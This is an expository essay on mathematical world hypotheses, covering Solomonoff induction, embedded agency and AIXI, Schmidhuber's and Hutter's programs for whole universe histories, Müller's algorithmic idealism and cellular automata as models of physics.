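# Mathematical objects proposed as hypotheses about a physical world

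## From predicting observations to describing a world

A world hypothesis is a mathematical object that describes a whole physical world without specifying what any observer in it sees. Interest in assigning probabilities to such objects grew out of the theory of ideal reasoning. The best-known account in that theory, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, assigns probabilities only to computer programs that print a reasoner's observations. To move from observations to worlds, theorists have to decide what kind of object a world is, such as a program, a grid of cells, a network of events or a set of states. They also have to decide when two descriptions pick out the same world, since otherwise a prior (the probabilities a reasoner holds before any evidence) may count one world several times.

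### Programs and their weights

Solomonoff's theory rests on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a person calculating by fixed rules on squared paper. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes the machine as having an endless tape of cells that each hold a 0, a 1 or a blank, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. The machine's current state and the scanned symbol determine what the head does (write a symbol or move one cell) and which state comes next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that, given a description of any other machine and an input, they do whatever that machine would do with the input. Once we fix a universal machine, a program is the string of bits we feed it.

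Typing bits at random produces any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a given short program is far more likely than a given long one. Solomonoff wanted to weight each output by the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that produce it, but in his first version the sum was infinite. Some programs ignore everything after their opening bits, so every continuation counted as another program with the same output. There are 2ᵏ continuations of length k, each carrying a factor of 2⁻ᵏ, so every length adds the same amount and the sum diverges.

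In the 1970s, Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin solved this problem by admitting only self-delimiting programs, meaning that the machine can determine where a program ends from the program itself, without reading past its last bit. No complete program is then the beginning of another. Each program of n bits corresponds to its own interval of length 2⁻ⁿ between 0 and 1, and since these intervals never overlap, the weights add up to at most 1. A program prior is a prior that gives each program p of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ.

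The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, roughly "print 01 a million times". But for more than three quarters of the strings of any given length, no program is more than two bits shorter than the string itself. Switching from one standard universal machine to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because each machine can simulate the other when given a fixed preamble.

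### Striking out programs

Soares (2015) describes the induction in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The environment is a machine with an output tape that only moves forward, so it can't change a bit after printing it. The reasoner sees one bit per turn. It starts with the program prior, and after each observation it discards every program that printed a different bit or no bit at all. Its probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that print a 1 next.

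Suppose the reasoner has seen 010101, and take just four programs out of the infinitely many. The lengths here are invented for the illustration.

| Program | Length in bits | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 8 | 00000000… |
| Alternate 0 and 1 for ever | 10 | 01010101… |
| Alternate for six bits, then print 1 for ever | 16 | 01010111… |
| Simulate a coast with a flashing lighthouse and print the reading of one light detector | 40 | 01010101… |

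At first the all-zeros program has the most weight, four times that of the next-heaviest program. The second observation eliminates it. The other three have all predicted six bits correctly. The 10-bit program outweighs the 16-bit one by 2⁶, or 64 to 1, and the lighthouse program has very little weight, so the reasoner expects a 0 next with a probability of about 98.5%. If the next bit is 0, the 16-bit program is eliminated too.

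The remaining two programs will always print the same bits, so no observation can change their relative odds. One simulates a coast with a sea, a tower and a lamp, while the other is only a loop. The odds favor the loop by 2³⁰ to 1, about a billion to one. Solomonoff induction treats the coast only as a means of producing output bits. The coast program's 40 bits also have to include instructions for finding the detector and copying out its reading, and the theory doesn't distinguish those instructions from the physics. Its hypotheses are sources of observations. The observations reach the reasoner through what Soares calls an observation channel, a fixed interface through which the environment sends data to a reasoner outside it.

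### How good the theory is at its own job

The guarantees for prediction are strong, and the main one has a short proof. Let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, counting only the bits each program needs to produce x. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) states the key property, called universality or dominance. For any machine T, M(x) is at least 2^(−k) times the probability that T gives to x, where k is the number of bits needed to describe T. Taking logarithms gives a bound on errors. If a predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, then M, Solomonoff's mixture, loses at most k bits more than a rival with a k-bit description, summed over all time. The inequality is still used in current research, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) includes it in its preliminaries.

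Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) is a good guide to what remains in dispute. Nobody can run the method, because any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable. The proof follows an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less.

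Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory vindicates Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The guarantee comes from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis in the class get some positive weight, not that simpler ones get more. The choice of universal machine is another problem, because although its effect becomes negligible as a sequence grows, the complexities of a given string on two machines can differ by any amount.

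These doubts matter more for a prior over worlds than for a prior over observation sequences. If a predictor starts with poor weights, evidence eventually corrects them. But no evidence can distinguish the loop from the lighthouse, so the prior alone decides between them. Agreement "up to a constant" also offers little reassurance here, because a world is a single object, not a growing sequence over which the constant becomes negligible.

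### A reasoner made of the world's own parts

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey, uses two characters to show why an agent might need hypotheses about a world rather than only about its observations. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives in the real world. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, is smaller than they are, and can be affected by things that don't reach her as images on a screen. A drug can change how she thinks, and a falling rock can kill her. Alexei's hypotheses have no place for either event, because his game can affect him only through what it shows on the screen.

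The standard formal model of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. Soares describes a simple situation that AIXI cannot represent. The agent may take one prize from a box of ten, or do a very heavy calculation to crack the box and take them all. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The outcome depends on how much the agent computes, but in Hutter's framework the environment receives only the agent's chosen actions.

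A further problem is that the world may be too large for the inductor's hypotheses. The full theory is uncomputable, but a bounded inductor could consider only programs shorter than l bits that run for at most t steps between observations. Running all of these programs takes the inductor more than t steps per turn, so any world that contains the inductor also needs more than t steps per turn and is excluded from its hypotheses. The inductor therefore gives zero probability to every world large enough to run it and, as Soares points out, to its own existence. Raising t does not help, because the inductor's own running time increases too. The unbounded version has a similar defect. AIXI is not in the class of environments it considers, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes, a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside its hypotheses.

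A defender of Solomonoff can fairly reply that the bound on losses holds even when the truth is missing from the list. *Embedded Agency* accepts that AIXI need not assume the world is computable in order to predict about as well as any computable rival. But the same passage lists problems that arise when the truth is missing, including problems with estimating hidden variables and identifying causal structure. These are tolerable for someone who wants only to forecast the next bit, but not for someone who wants to know what the world consists of, or for an agent with goals out in the world. Soares imagines scoring an agent by the amount of diamond in existence, measured as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Computing that score requires identifying the atoms, which are not labelled in a program or a record of its outputs.

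One can also try to repair the existing theory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try the most direct change, which is to treat the agent's own actions as more bits in the sequence it predicts. They show that the result can fail on a very easy task. On some sequences where every second bit copies the one before it, the unnormalised universal distribution never settles on the right prediction. The failure requires adversarially chosen actions, which a real agent might never take, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes it for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a variant with "reflective oracles", devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same oracle and randomise where a definite answer would produce a paradox. An agent of this kind belongs to its own class of environments,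 but it still has unlimited computing power, and its hypotheses are still about the data it receives.

### What a theory of worlds has to supply

Soares calls the task of learning about a world from inside it "naturalized induction." He identifies three questions that Solomonoff answered for his own problem but that nobody has answered for naturalized induction.

1. Which environments should a reasoner have to learn? Almost no Turing machine contains a given reasoner, and it is hard to say what "contains" means.
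2. How should one score it? A reasoner in the world can build new sensors, or act on its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should earn credit.
3. Against which distribution over environments should the scoring take place? It should favour simple worlds, but simplicity needs a definition for whatever kind of object a world turns out to be.

Soares's most relevant question here concerns the set of possible environments. The set must include the actual world, so it must be a set of "possible realities", and he asks, "what structure is this?" The set of all Turing machines may be too narrow. The Standard Model of particle physics appears computable to any finite precision, but physicists once had equally good grounds for thinking the world was Newtonian, and a reasoner that may one day know more physics than its designers should not be limited by their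 guess. An earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring places the agent entirely inside the environment's computation. Soares thinks this does little to answer the question, because it assumes a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment.

Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, divides the problem differently, into five parts:

- finding the points at which Solomonoff-style reasoners break down, such as the "anvil problem" of an agent that cannot foresee the end of its own observations when an anvil lands on its hardware;
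- choosing the formalism in which to state hypotheses;
- deciding how exotic the hypotheses may be, given that people cannot rule out time travel or physical processes that no Turing machine could imitate;
- setting sensible priors for the links between a reasoner's internal states and the physical things it posits;
- taking account of the fact that the reasoner exists, perhaps in several copies.

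Bensinger mentions three options for the formalism: algorithmic, automata-theoretic and model-theoretic. An algorithmic hypothesis is a program. An automata-theoretic one consists of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next, as in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same local rule. A model-theoretic hypothesis is a collection of things with relations among them, which makes certain sentences of a formal language true. It doesn't have to run, so it could describe a world that no computer can simulate. The choice of formalism therefore limits how exotic the hypotheses can be. It also determines what "simple" can mean.

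### Bridge rules and sameness

A world hypothesis without a channel predicts no observations until someone adds a bridge rule, which maps parts of the world to the reasoner's observations. Suppose a world contains only a lamp that alternates between off and on. Under the rule "the reasoner receives a 1 whenever the lamp is on", this world yields 010101. Under the rule "the reasoner receives a 1 whenever the lamp has just changed", it yields only 1s. A different world, where the lamp is always on, also yields 010101 if the rule itself alternates between 0 and 1, so evidence bears only on a world and a rule together.

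Bensinger warns that a permanent line between the two kinds of hypothesis is risky, because we might penalise complexity in one too heavily compared with the other. If complex bridge rules are penalised too lightly, a rule that lists all the observations will fit any world. *Embedded Agency* raises a more basic worry, that it may be a mistake to describe the world first and add the observer afterwards, which takes what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a "view from nowhere". Babies do not seem to learn that way.

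Some world hypotheses differ only in notation. If we label the lamp's states "on" and "off" in one object and "1" and "0" in another, the two objects are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the elements of one turns it into the other. More exactly, two objects are isomorphic when their elements can be paired one-to-one so that a relation holds among elements of the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the second. A cycle of two states and a cycle of four are not isomorphic, because no such pairing exists.

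Suppose that the lamp is lit in the second and fourth states of the longer cycle and dark in the first and third, and that nothing else in that world depends on which state it is in. Anyone living there would see the same flicker as in the two-state world. The extra states are unobservable structure, meaning that they make no difference to any possible observation within the world. One could count the two cycles as rival hypotheses and divide the probability between them, or treat them as a single hypothesis that the longer cycle describes with redundant states. The mathematics of isomorphism does not settle which is right. Defining a prior over worlds therefore requires deciding what kind of mathematical object a world is and when two such objects count as the same hypothesis.

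## Programs that output the whole history of a universe

The earlier lighthouse program simulated a whole coast but printed only the readings of one light detector. If it printed the entire coast instead, from the first moment to the last, its output would be a history, meaning a complete record of a world from beginning to end, written as one mathematical object. The most direct proposal for a world hypothesis is that a world is a string of this kind, like the file of a three-dimensional film of all space and time. The file has no special place for a viewer, and the world counts as simple if a short program prints it.

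### Schmidhuber's list of computable universes

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe on one big computer. The computer is a universal Turing machine with a one-way output tape and three symbols: 0, 1 and the comma. A program's output before the first comma is the state of its universe at the big bang, the output between the first and second commas is the state one time step later, and so on. For example, the output "1,10,11,100" describes a universe whose state counts upwards in binary. Schmidhuber assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that each state takes a finite number of bits.

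The machine can't run the programs one after another, because some of them never stop. So it gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on down the list. It eventually computes every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants of a universe cannot notice the delays between the computation of one moment and the next.

A program that runs every universe is very short, much shorter than the shortest program for almost any single universe. Most histories, like most strings, can hardly be compressed, so the shortest program that outputs one is usually about as long as the history itself. Of the histories of any given length, fewer than one in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, has a program more than ten symbols shorter than itself.

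Schmidhuber uses the program prior to say which universe is probably ours. His alphabet has three symbols, so the weights are powers of 1/3 rather than 1/2. A history gets the total weight of the programs that print it and halt, and the shortest programs contribute most of that total. Our universe has been orderly so far, so Schmidhuber concludes that a short program probably runs it and that the universe will probably stay orderly.

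### Machines that can revise their output

A one-way tape excludes some worlds that have a finite and definite description. Three years later, Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* described a universe whose apparent noise comes from the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. The nth bit of noise is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs stops, and 0 if it runs forever. A machine that can't take back a printed bit would have to determine in finite time whether the nth program ever stops, which Turing proved no machine can do for every n.

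A machine that can rewrite its output avoids this difficulty by writing 0 for every noise bit, simulating all the programs in turn, and changing the nth bit to 1 if program n stops. Each bit changes at most once, so any finite stretch of the history eventually stops changing, although an observer could not tell when it had. Schmidhuber calls a string describable if some finite program computes it while revising each bit only finitely many times.

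Letting a machine revise its output can also make a world much simpler. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when its program is a run of coin tosses. On a one-way machine, the shortest description of the first n bits of Ω is about n bits long. On a machine that may revise its output, as long as each new version comes later in alphabetical order than the last, the length grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A million bits of Ω then take a few dozen bits to describe, plus a constant. Machines that can revise freely have short descriptions of still other strings. The earlier result that changing the universal machine alters complexity by at most a constant therefore holds only among machines of one type. Between types, the difference can exceed any constant, so which worlds are simple depends partly on the type of machine.

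Allowing the larger set of worlds creates two problems. No machine can determine, even by revising its answer finitely many times, whether the output of an arbitrary program will ever settle, so no procedure can remove from the list all the programs that fail to describe a world. More seriously, Schmidhuber shows that the widest class of priors he considers has no universal member, so it offers no counterpart to the main guarantee for Solomonoff induction. The class associated with alphabetical revision does have a universal member, which makes it easier to defend.

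Schmidhuber himself prefers a narrower prior, the "speed prior", which gives less weight to histories that take longer to compute. Under this prior, the probability that our universe will last 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The prior also implies that events that look random, such as the decay of a nucleus, follow a pattern that a short, fast program generates and that physicists have yet to find.

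### Hutter's pair of programs

A film of everything does not tell an observer what to expect, because it contains no mark for "you are here". Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, supplies the missing part with a second program. The first program, q, prints the universe u. The second, s, reads u and prints o, the data that one observer receives. Hutter's stand-in for an observer is a video camera. In symbols:

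u = UTM(q)

o = UTM(s, u)

Here UTM is a universal Turing machine. The output u is a world hypothesis, and s is a bridge rule. Hutter calls q a theory of everything and the pair (q, s) a complete one. Among the pairs whose o matches the observer's record so far, bit for bit, he selects the one with the least

Length(q) + Length(s)

and lets it run on to predict what the observer will see next.

Without the second term, absurd theories would score best. For example, the whole numbers written in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111 and so on) and joined together give 11011100101110111…, the binary version of Champernowne's number. Every finite string occurs somewhere in this sequence, so if the history of our universe is finite, the sequence contains a recording of it at any resolution. A few lines of code print the whole sequence, so on Length(q) alone this theory scores better than any theory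 in physics. But it predicts nothing, because every possible past occurs in it followed by every possible future.

The sequence is useful only to someone who knows where our world is in it. The film of our world, read as a binary number, is its own address in the sequence, and any other address from which we could recover the film is also a description of it. So s has to describe our world in full, and q and s together are no shorter than a q that described our world directly.

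The output of the Great Programmer's machine is a milder case. It contains every computable universe, and s can pick out ours by stating the program q that generates it. The total length is then the ordinary theory's Length(q) + Length(s), plus a constant. Hutter observes that a multiverse of all computable worlds is nearly as good as whatever theory physicists find, but never better.

The same comparison applies to the historical dispute over whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre, with all the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the data. The Earth-centred model has a short s because it describes more or less directly what the tables record. The Sun-centred model has a simpler q, but its s must convert the planets' positions into a view from a moving Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would be better only if it saved more length in q than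 it added in s. But the Sun-centred model is also more accurate, and the Earth-centred model needs a list of corrections that adds to its length.

### The price of a bridge rule

Hutter estimates what it takes to find one person in a universe like ours.

| To pick out | From among | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | About 3 × 10²² stars that have ever existed, in order of creation | 75 |
| The Earth | 8 planets | 3 |
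| One person | 7 billion people | 33 |

Specifying our location takes 111 bits in total. Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model plus gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Even the lower figure is 16,000 bits, more than a hundred times the number needed for the location. Hutter concludes that placing us somewhere unremarkable in a huge universe counts very little against a theory.

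Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, whose theory replaces bridge rules with joint beliefs about physics and computation, think that the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws. This conflicts less with Hutter's estimate than it appears to, because his 111 bits specify only a location and leave out perception. An index into a list of stars is useful only to a program that can recognise a star in a string of bits, and s has to include that program. The program must also recognise planets and people, follow one person around, and turn some part of that person's physics into 0s and 1s. Kosoy and Appel count this whole translation, for instance from a quantum wave function to the pixels of a camera.

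Hutter mentions using coordinates instead of lists, which would avoid the need to recognise stars. It takes around 800 bits to specify a single Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) anywhere in the observable universe and a single moment on the matching time scale. That is still a short description, but it fixes only one point at one moment. The rule must also track a moving observer and specify which physical differences at that place count as a 1.

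Nobody has written out such a rule, so both sides are guessing. For a human observer, Kosoy and Appel's guess seems more likely if Hutter's lower figure for the laws is right. That figure corresponds to about 2,000 characters, and a routine that finds an optic nerve in a record of particles or fields and decodes its signals seems unlikely to fit in that space. The rule might be much shorter for a camera with a digital memory.

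The bound on Solomonoff's losses implies that an extra kilobyte of bridge rule adds at most a kilobyte's worth of mistakes in total, so one could argue that the length hardly matters. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can fare much worse. An agent rewarded only for entering the right six-digit password may need a million tries, although the password takes only about 20 bits to write down.

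They also have an objection that does not depend on the total. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. The hypothesis "everything is different once all the pixels have gone black" needs only a few extra bits, because an all-black image is a simple pattern in o. But a towel over a lens is a complicated physical event, and nobody expects it to alter the laws of nature. A prior that lets hypotheses refer to the observer's data in only a few bits therefore gives this sort of exception too much probability.

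### What the string adds to the world

Even without s, a string has features that the world it describes may lack, such as a division into moments. Schmidhuber's commas divide the history of a universe into states that each cover all of space at once. In special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and the physics favours none of them. A program that prints a relativistic world state by state therefore has to choose one way of slicing it. Hutter's machine may instead fill in the bits of u in any order, provided it writes each one only once, and s waits for any bit it needs, but every event still has a numbered place on the tape.

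The numbering usually comes from a coordinate grid. Hutter shows how a string can describe continuous spacetime exactly, using a world of tiny balls as his example. He numbers all the points whose four coordinates are fractions and sets bit i to 1 if a ball occupies point i. The points can be numbered because there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers, and they lie close enough together to fix where every ball is. The method works for any space in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every other point, and Hutter notes that all the spaces used in established physics are of this kind. However, moving the origin of the grid by a metre generally produces a different string even though no ball has moved, so a prior over strings treats two descriptions of the same world as different worlds.

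Those additions are mostly bookkeeping, but the limit on precision can exclude worlds. The Standard Model has about 20 constants that physicists can only measure, and a program can hold only finitely many digits of each. Hutter answers that data never justify more. For well-behaved models, n observations fix a constant to an accuracy of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log₂ n bits, so a million observations justify about ten bits plus a fixed overhead. This is enough for prediction but less satisfactory as a description of the world, because the program must compute with a definite value, and nothing supports the digits beyond those ten bits.

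This hypothesis requires that some program can print the universe's whole history, which Hutter lists among his assumptions. If the digits of a constant of nature follow no rule, or if quantum events are truly random and never cease, no program prints the history of our world and nothing else. Machines that can revise their earlier output can produce more histories, but still only countably many, and there are uncountably many infinite strings.

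For random worlds, Hutter replaces the single history with a program that computes a probability for every history, and adds the term |log₂ P(o)|, the number of bits needed to record the random outcomes. For example, the data 110010010000111111… are the binary digits of π. Treating them as coin tosses takes one bit per digit, whereas a program for π has a fixed length, so it is shorter once there are enough digits. Similarly, a physicist could replace quantum randomness with a hidden rule if anyone found a short one. Until then, the best theory of this type describes a probability distribution over histories rather than a single history.

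### Starting from the observer instead

Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, avoids these questions by not positing a world. *Law without law* (Müller 2017) begins with "observer states", finite strings of bits that each record everything an observer perceives and remembers at one moment, whether consciously or not. The latest version of the theory is called algorithmic idealism. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026) presents it with objections from the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external world, and Müller's replies.

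The theory has two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about you at a given moment, including your past and future, depends only on your state, now called a "self state". The second is that your next state is random, with the probabilities that an ideal method of induction would give it. In the simplest model, you are in state x and will next be in x0 or x1. The chance that the new bit is b is

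P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

where P is Solomonoff's mixture, rescaled so that the two chances add up to 1. Solomonoff used these numbers as a reasoner's expectations. Müller takes them to be the law that governs what actually happens to you. The model assumes that nobody ever forgets anything, which Müller regards as a temporary simplification.

The appearance of a world then follows as a theorem. Any computable probabilistic world W, together with a computable pointer that tracks one string of bits inside it, such as the contents of a brain, gives that string a set of probabilities μ. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ, your chances P approach μ as your state grows. In that case, you will have experiences as if you lived in W. This lower bound is higher for simpler worlds, but μ depends on the pointer as well as on the laws,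 so K(μ) has to cover both. Müller's exponent therefore still includes the bridge rule that Hutter adds to a world, and the question of how long that rule is remains.

Suppose Alice sees Bob in her apparent world. That world gives probabilities for what Bob will do, while Bob's own state gives probabilities for what he will experience. The theory does not assume that the two sets of probabilities agree, so their agreement has to be proved. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), Müller counts Bob as a real first-person perspective when they nearly match. According to McQueen and Müller, they do if Bob's state is much more complex than the shortest program for his behaviour in Alice's world. When they don't match, Müller calls Bob a "probabilistic zombie".

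Müller's theory is attractive because it answers questions that ordinary physics does not address. Some cosmological models predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of random matter, complete with false memories. If they outnumber ordinary observers, then counting observers suggests that you are probably one of them and about to disintegrate. In Müller's theory the count is irrelevant. You should expect an orderly next moment because, given your present state, it compresses better than a sudden dissolution into noise. *Algorithmic Idealism*, in a 2026 version, also implies that switching off a computer simulation does not generally end the lives of the people in it. Nobody outside the simulation could check such a prediction, but Müller argues that success with ordinary, checkable predictions would count in favour of the others.

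McQueen's main objection is that it is unclear what the theory's chances are chances of. Suppose surgeons split a brain and house the two halves in separate bodies, and the theory gives each half about an even chance of being your next state. If a self moves from state to state, it enters one half and leaves the other without one. If a self is only a series of connected states, something must connect them. In a physical world, continuity in space and time does this, but the states here are abstract strings, and each has many possible successors. Müller replies that both halves are equally conscious and that the theory needs no lasting self. He compares its chances to those of quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they are chances of. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physicists can check quantum probabilities against shared records of experiments,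 whereas after such a split there is no shared fact about which half was "next".

McQueen also questions Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains. A self state includes unconscious information, so it might contain traces of the chaos around the brain, which would make disintegration the predictable next step. Müller's answer is stronger here. In nearly all such brains, the surroundings are random noise unrelated to the brain's contents, so the state holds no information that could help predict the next input.

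A different argument for realism, due to Rischel, criticises AIXI's prior over programs by comparing it with an alternative. AIXI's prior covers programs that take in an agent's actions and output its sense impressions. The alternative covers programs for whole worlds, and the reasoner conditions on the world being complicated enough to contain observers. Under AIXI's prior, our laws of physics are surprisingly complicated, since they need at least tens or hundreds of bits and a much shorter program could have shown the agent an almost empty scene. Under the alternative, they may be little more complicated than any world with an observer has to be. The laws also favour nobody's frame of reference. Under AIXI's prior, it is an odd coincidence that a program that only has to produce my impressions should simulate laws that give me no special role and then pick out one point of view in the simulated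 world, and another that I find in this world a brain that seems to contain a copy of my mind.

Rischel's argument also bears on Müller, who starts from an observer's data too. Müller's theorem allows for a brain that encodes the observer's state, and a world with simple laws is a good explanation of a state as rich as a human being's. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of our kind of world. If the laws and the pointer together take 16,000 bits, that bound is 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, while the guaranteed probability that a state that begins empty will grow into an endless row of zeros is much higher. The whole-world prior avoids this problem by conditioning on observers, which requires a test of whether a given string contains one.

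## Cellular automata as models of physics

When a program prints a world's history as a string, distance exists only in the way we read the string. A cellular automaton is a narrower kind of hypothesis that already contains space and a law of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, four things define one:

- a lattice, meaning a regular grid of cells in one or more dimensions;
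- a finite set of states, with every cell in exactly one state at each moment;
- a neighbourhood, meaning the same finite arrangement of nearby cells for every cell;
- a local rule f, which takes the states in a cell's neighbourhood and gives that cell's next state.

All cells update at once. If c(u) is the state of cell u, and n₁ to nₖ are the steps from a cell to the members of its neighbourhood, then the next grid c′ is

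c′(u) = f(c(u + n₁), …, c(u + nₖ))

with the same f for every u.

John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, has a square grid and two states, "live" and "dead". A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of the eight cells around it are live. A live cell stays live if two or three of them are, and otherwise it dies. Here are two steps of a five-cell pattern called a glider, with # for a live cell:

```
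start      step 1     step 2
. # .      . . .      . . .
. . #      # . #      . . #
# # #      . # #      # . #
. . .      . # .      . # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left cell of the third row die because each has only one live neighbour. The left cell of the second row and the middle cell of the fourth become live because each has three live neighbours. The centre of the second row has five and stays dead. In the second step, the left cell of the second row dies with one live neighbour and the middle cell of the third row dies with four, while two more cells become live. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right, so the glider travels across the grid although the rule includes nothing about motion.

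### What the hypothesis fixes

A cellular automaton becomes a world hypothesis once we add an initial grid, because the rule and the grid together determine the whole history. The rule can be very short. If the cells lie on a line, have two states, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two nearest neighbours, there are eight possible neighbourhood patterns and 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, so eight bits specify one. The initial grid may need far more bits, unless it is mostly blank or a short program generates it.

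A program can print any cellular automaton history that starts from a computable grid, so these worlds are a subset of the ones that programs can print. The two classes differ in which exceptions have short descriptions. A short program can reverse every bit of the world at step 1,000, or apply one law here and another on Mars. A local rule can't depend on the date or a cell's address, so any such exception has to come from the states of the cells. Nor can a local rule include a short exception for a towel over the camera, because it depends only on adjacent cells and not on the camera's picture.

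These restrictions do not limit what the world can compute, because Life can simulate a universal Turing machine. However, decoding a world that exists only as a simulation on a grid of gliders requires a long bridge rule, so the hypothesis is attractive mainly if our physics resembles the automaton's own behaviour.

### The claim that physics is one

Konrad Zuse, a German pioneer of computing, suggested in the 1960s that the universe computes itself on a cellular automaton. In 1977, Tommaso Toffoli began using automata to model physical laws directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that computing with differential equations was a roundabout way to describe nature. Physicists first idealise nature into continuous equations, then break the equations into discrete steps, and finally round the numbers to fit a computer's memory, whereas an automaton needs none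 of these stages.

In 1993, Edward Fredkin made the stronger claim, which he called "Finite Nature", that every physical quantity, including space and time, is discrete and that any small volume contains a finite amount of information. He concluded that physics works like a cellular automaton at the most basic level. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram also looked for a simple program underlying the known laws of physics, though he later turned to rewriting systems, which don't start from a fixed grid.

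One motive for such proposals is Richard Feynman's complaint that a computer would need infinitely many operations to work out what happens in even a tiny region of continuous space. Another is Andrew Ilachinski's thought experiment about a scientist who sees only the patterns of a one-dimensional automaton. The scientist would probably catalogue its "particles" and their collisions, and might never suspect that one small table of rules produced them all. The thought experiment shows that we could live in an automaton without noticing, but it is not evidence that we do. There is still no generally accepted derivation of today's continuous physics from an automaton.

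### Rules that run backwards

The Game of Life is a poor candidate for a model of physics because it destroys information. A grid with one live cell and an empty grid both lead to an empty grid, so the present doesn't determine the past. The microscopic laws of established physics do allow us to calculate the past from the present. In quantum mechanics, the evolution of an undisturbed system is unitary, which implies that different states never merge.

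An automaton is reversible if every grid has exactly one predecessor. Few randomly chosen rules qualify, and *On the Conjugacy Problem of Cellular Automata* (Kari and Jalonen, 2019) notes that no algorithm can decide in general which two-dimensional rules do. Theorists therefore design rules to be reversible from the start.

A second-order rule uses the last two grids. *On generalization of reversible second-order cellular automata* (2013) gives the recipe, which starts from any local rule f with n states:

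next state = f(current neighbourhood) − previous state (modulo n)

Rearranging gives

previous state = f(current neighbourhood) − next state (modulo n)

so the same formula runs the world in either direction. For example, let f add a cell's left and right neighbours modulo 2.

| Time | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 |

At time 3 the middle cell is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. We can recover its state at time 1 from the last two rows alone by adding its neighbours at time 2 and subtracting its own state at time 3, which again gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The full state of this world at any moment consists of two rows, so each cell effectively has n² states.

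Toffoli and Norman Margolus divided a square grid into blocks of two by two cells and applied the same one-to-one replacement to every block. With two states per cell, a block has 16 possible contents, and any permutation of those 16 can serve as the rule. At the next step the blocks shift diagonally by one cell, so information can cross the old block boundaries. Applying the inverse replacements in reverse order runs the automaton backwards. *Local Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata* (2007) points out that this stretches the original definition of a cellular automaton, because the law is not quite the same at every place and time.

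### Directions and frames of rest

In Conway's Game of Life, a disturbance can spread by at most one cell per step, including diagonally, so the region it can reach is a growing square, whereas a flash of light spreads as a sphere. Topa (2026), in *Fermionic quantum field theories as probabilistic cellular automata in three dimensions*, proves that for the simplest kind of particle, the corners remain however small the cells are.

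The theorem concerns a single particle on an otherwise empty lattice, under a reversible local rule that conserves the number of particles. The particle has finitely many internal states, so it must eventually repeat them. Its velocity is the distance it covers in one cycle divided by the length of the cycle. That allows only finitely many velocities, whereas light can travel in any direction. Shrinking the cells and the time step by the same factor does not change these velocities.

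To get around this, Topa fills space with random bits that can change the particle's internal state, and so its direction. Averaged over the bits, long waves travel at the same speed in every direction, but the averaged signal fades almost completely before finishing one oscillation. Topa can avoid the fading by imposing conditions at both the start and the end of a history, but it is then unclear whether the resulting numbers can serve as probabilities. Large numbers of particles are easier to model, and simple lattice models already reproduce the large-scale flow of fluids.

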